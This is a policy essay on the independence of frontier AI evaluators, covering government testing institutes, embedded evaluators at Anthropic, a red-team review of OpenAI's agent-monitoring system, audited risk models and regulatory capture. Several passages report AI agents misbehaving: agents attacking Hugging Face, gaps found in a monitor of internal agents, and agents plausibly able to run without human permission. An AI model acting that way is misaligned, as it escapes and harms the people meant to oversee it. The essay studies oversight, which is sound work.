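Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. These terms removed most of the direct financial conflict. They had less effect on his outlook as someone who still worked in technology investment, though the government presumably wanted him partly for that background.

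A conflict of interest that comes from a current job is harder to remove. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain as ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, how it would protect ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

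Finally, she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford's seems like a likely example. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, so a chair who stepped aside whenever Anthropic had an interest might have missed many of the agency's important decisions. Financial News later reported that he had left the post.

### Tours of duty and secondments

Michael Kratsios's "tours of duty" would bring company researchers into the American testing centre for a limited time. The government would choose and pay them, could dismiss them, and would decide what to publish.

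Terms like Hogarth's would cover recruits' shares but not their next jobs. A government could keep recruits away from their former employer's models for two years, a restriction like the one the European Food Safety Authority placed on its experts. It could also stop them from joining a company whose models they had recently tested. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a strict version of the second rule would exclude most of the jobs a recruit might want afterwards, and many people would probably refuse the posting.

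A secondment directly from a company would be riskier, because the engineer's promotion would still depend on the company while the government was judging its products or its rivals' products. US law doesn't let companies second staff to federal agencies under its main exchange scheme. That restriction seems right for people who rate risks, but less obviously so for engineers who only explain how a system works and help list hazards, although the government can also learn those things in interviews.

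Public employment doesn't protect testers from their own government, as the White House's treatment of the American centre showed. Testers on a tour of duty would need some protection from political dismissal, as well as rules about their ties to companies.

A small staff can also make a legal requirement meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, made this point in comments on a proposed American framework that would require the testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so Congress could weaken the rule just by underfunding the centre. The think tank also questioned the framework's reliance on private assessors, because the assessment industry barely exists. It thought government staff could do the work faster and more independently, since there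 are only about five frontier developers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, models and records. In the best-known proposal for embedded evaluators, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for its competitors.

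In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others were compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors, who work for the state, whereas Anthropic selects its own evaluators. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices could also come to share its outlook, as Kwak suggests can happen to financial regulators. Rotating them would reduce that risk, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

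Anthropic's first full-access arrangement began in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

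Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. A trial period is a normal precaution with a new partner, but it gives an evaluator who hopes for more access a reason to write a first report that the company will like. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, in which Hogarth had held shares.

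Control over publication was already disputed before the METR agreement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, a few weeks after both had publicly supported independent findings (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

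The companies reasonably fear that an evaluator will take trade secrets to a rival, but some of the remedies under discussion could make the evaluations worse. One would have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which might make engineers less willing to describe a hazard their managers had dismissed. METR has asked for private staff interviews. Another remedy would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This could make them more dependent on the firm they assess, and the drug-committee studies found the clearest bias among experts tied to a single company.

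An earlier investigation shows how this dependence can affect a report even if the company has no veto. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redacted information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

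They deserve credit for admitting this, and their worry was probably justified. An evaluator who embarrasses one company may get less access to all of them. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings and be protected from retaliation. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would do more than a promise, especially if a public body chose the evaluators.

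There is less agreement on how to pay evaluators. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess and should not depend on it financially. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure their funding. One way to fund them would be a levy on every developer, distributed by a public body.

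Six evaluators at each of five frontier developers would cost $9 million a year, assuming $300,000 per evaluator, including overheads. That is nearly all of the American testing centre's $10 million budget, but trivial compared with what these companies spend on computing.

### The review at OpenAI

The best evidence for deep access comes from a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that the two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitoring settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

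METR and Redwood found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring system that the company had not known about, and described them in a 61-page internal report. OpenAI was already extending its monitoring during the review, so the extension wasn't simply a result of the review. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

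The exercise took about six person-weeks, so outsiders don't need years inside a company to find hazards that its own staff have missed. This casts some doubt on the idea that industry contributes mainly by listing hazards. The two reviewers worked for nonprofits, and their access and skill seem to have mattered more than their employers. They still relied on OpenAI's engineers, who had written the documents and answered their questions.

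This was one short review at a company that had agreed to it, and nobody knows how many gaps the reviewers missed. The public also learned much less than OpenAI did, because METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact it, and they could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected future reviews to be more open, and METR's later agreement with Anthropic is, at least in its written terms.

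A gap in monitoring is a hazard, but someone still has to judge how much it matters. METR tried to make this kind of judgment earlier in 2026, in a pilot with four companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission, and concluded that they plausibly had all three. This finding is a useful warning, but a regulator would find it hard to compare "plausibly" with a legal limit.

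### Risk models that developers build and others check

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a more numerical approach as one option. Developers would have to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and a regulator would compare the results with limits it had set in advance before allowing the release of an AI model. Touzet and colleagues would adapt the event trees and fault trees that engineers already use for reactors and aircraft.

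A risk model in their sense sets out the steps that lead from a hazard to harm and estimates how likely and how severe each step is. They complain that AI developers mostly stop at measuring what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test is an input to this estimate, but it doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do.

Consider an invented example. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with an attack on a power grid. The model's training makes it refuse all but one attempt in 100. A separate filter then blocks all but one in 100 of the answers that get past this. One in 50 of the criminals who receive help succeeds:

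1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.002

That is one successful attack every 500 years, which would comfortably meet a limit of one per century. But suppose that any trick that defeats the model's training also defeats the filter. The filter then adds no protection:

1,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.2

The estimate is now one attack every five years, 100 times the first figure. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risks tend to neglect such dependencies. A good auditor would look for them first, which would require testing the two safeguards together.

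Developers are the obvious choice to build the risk model because they know how the safeguards work, but they would also know what limit they had to meet. A developer whose first estimate was slightly above that limit could look for an assumption to relax, much as Boeing's analysts relied on a non-standard discount for the 737 MAX software. Auditors should therefore be able to change the assumptions and rerun the model, and regulators should see both sets of results.

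The figures will also be much less certain than those for a pump or valve. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, whereas an AI model's behaviour emerges from training, and its developers have no complete description of how it works. If the estimated rate of attacks on the power grid ranged from one in 20 years to one in 2,000, the model could pass or fail depending on which figure the regulator used, so the regulator should choose in advance. If it chose the pessimistic end of the range, companies would gain by supplying data that narrowed the uncertainty.

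Touzet and colleagues leave open who should do the modelling and auditing and how to share the results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would carry them out and decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. As evidence, he claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another that it took more seriously.

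According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the White House accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The companies already choose their auditors, and through these meetings they could also end up writing the standards those auditors apply.

### The EU's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission appoints a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must publicly declare their interests. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

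The panel can send a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses access. Britain's testers have no such legal powers, so they have to ask companies for access.

The independence rule bars current company engineers from the panel, so the panel loses their knowledge. The Commission's legal powers partly make up for this, but a demand for documents produces only what somebody has written down. The OpenAI reviewers combined documents with interviews, and an EU evaluation would probably need to do the same. The Commission also decides whom to appoint and reappoint, and what to do about an alert, so the panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission.

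| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessors | Who pays | Who can remove them | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's institute | Government | Government | Government, though a company can withdraw its models | The institute, within limits of security and commercial secrecy |
| Tours of duty | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not fully settled; Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it | Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement | METR, subject to redactions it can challenge |
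| Audited risk models | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Public bodies | European Commission, at least by not reappointing them | Mostly the European Commission |

### Influence that staffing rules don't reach

All these arrangements regulate the people who assess a model, but companies can also influence what governments think is worth assessing. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts about this influence in 17 interviews in January and February 2024.

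| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Arguing the company's case to officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing researchers whom officials listen to |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what information reaches officials |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people and firms |
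| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

The experts most often named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy, and this happens before a government appoints anyone. Even a fully independent panel will miss a hazard if the government never asks about it. Most of the experts worried that industry would secure weak rules or none at all, whereas people who allege capture in AI often claim that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy did not yet reflect capture.

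The counts show only which channels these experts considered important. Wei and colleagues chose people partly through referrals, contacted no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and gave participants a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Even if the 17 experts had been a random sample, seven positive answers would be compatible with anything from about a fifth to two-thirds of all experts agreeing. Interviews also cannot show that a company's influence changed a particular policy, or that the change was bad for the public. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they might have disagreed about what counted as bad. They answered more than two years before the White House accord and the dispute over embedded evaluators.

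*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much more critical. It lists 27 mechanisms that they believe enable capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In many of these, companies framed the public debate, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers regard governments as partners in capture and want the public to treat it as an emergency. One of their examples weakens the case for relying on the EU's panel. They say that industry helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that successive drafts diluted it until protections for human rights became optional. Industry may therefore have influenced the standards the panel works with, even if the panel's members are independent.

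Their count doesn't measure how much capture there is, as they acknowledge. It also uses a broad idea of capture. One of the two most common categories covers companies breaking or stretching copyright, privacy and other laws. That may be serious misconduct, but a company can break a law without influencing the people who wrote or enforce it. Few of the 249 instances would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

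The usual reply to such critics is that a government can't judge these systems without staff who have worked at the companies. Wei and colleagues partly agree, and consider some industry participation desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a better understanding of the technology. The experience of Britain's institute also supports the reply, since it won the industry's respect partly by hiring from the companies. Without such staff, officials might have to accept a developer's account of its own tests.

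People with relevant experience need not be current employees of the company. Britain's recruits had left their old jobs, and the reviewers at OpenAI worked for nonprofits. Current employees are hardest to replace when a model is still in training and few people outside the company have seen how it behaves. An assessor can interview those employees in private, check their accounts against the company's records, and rate the hazards without them.
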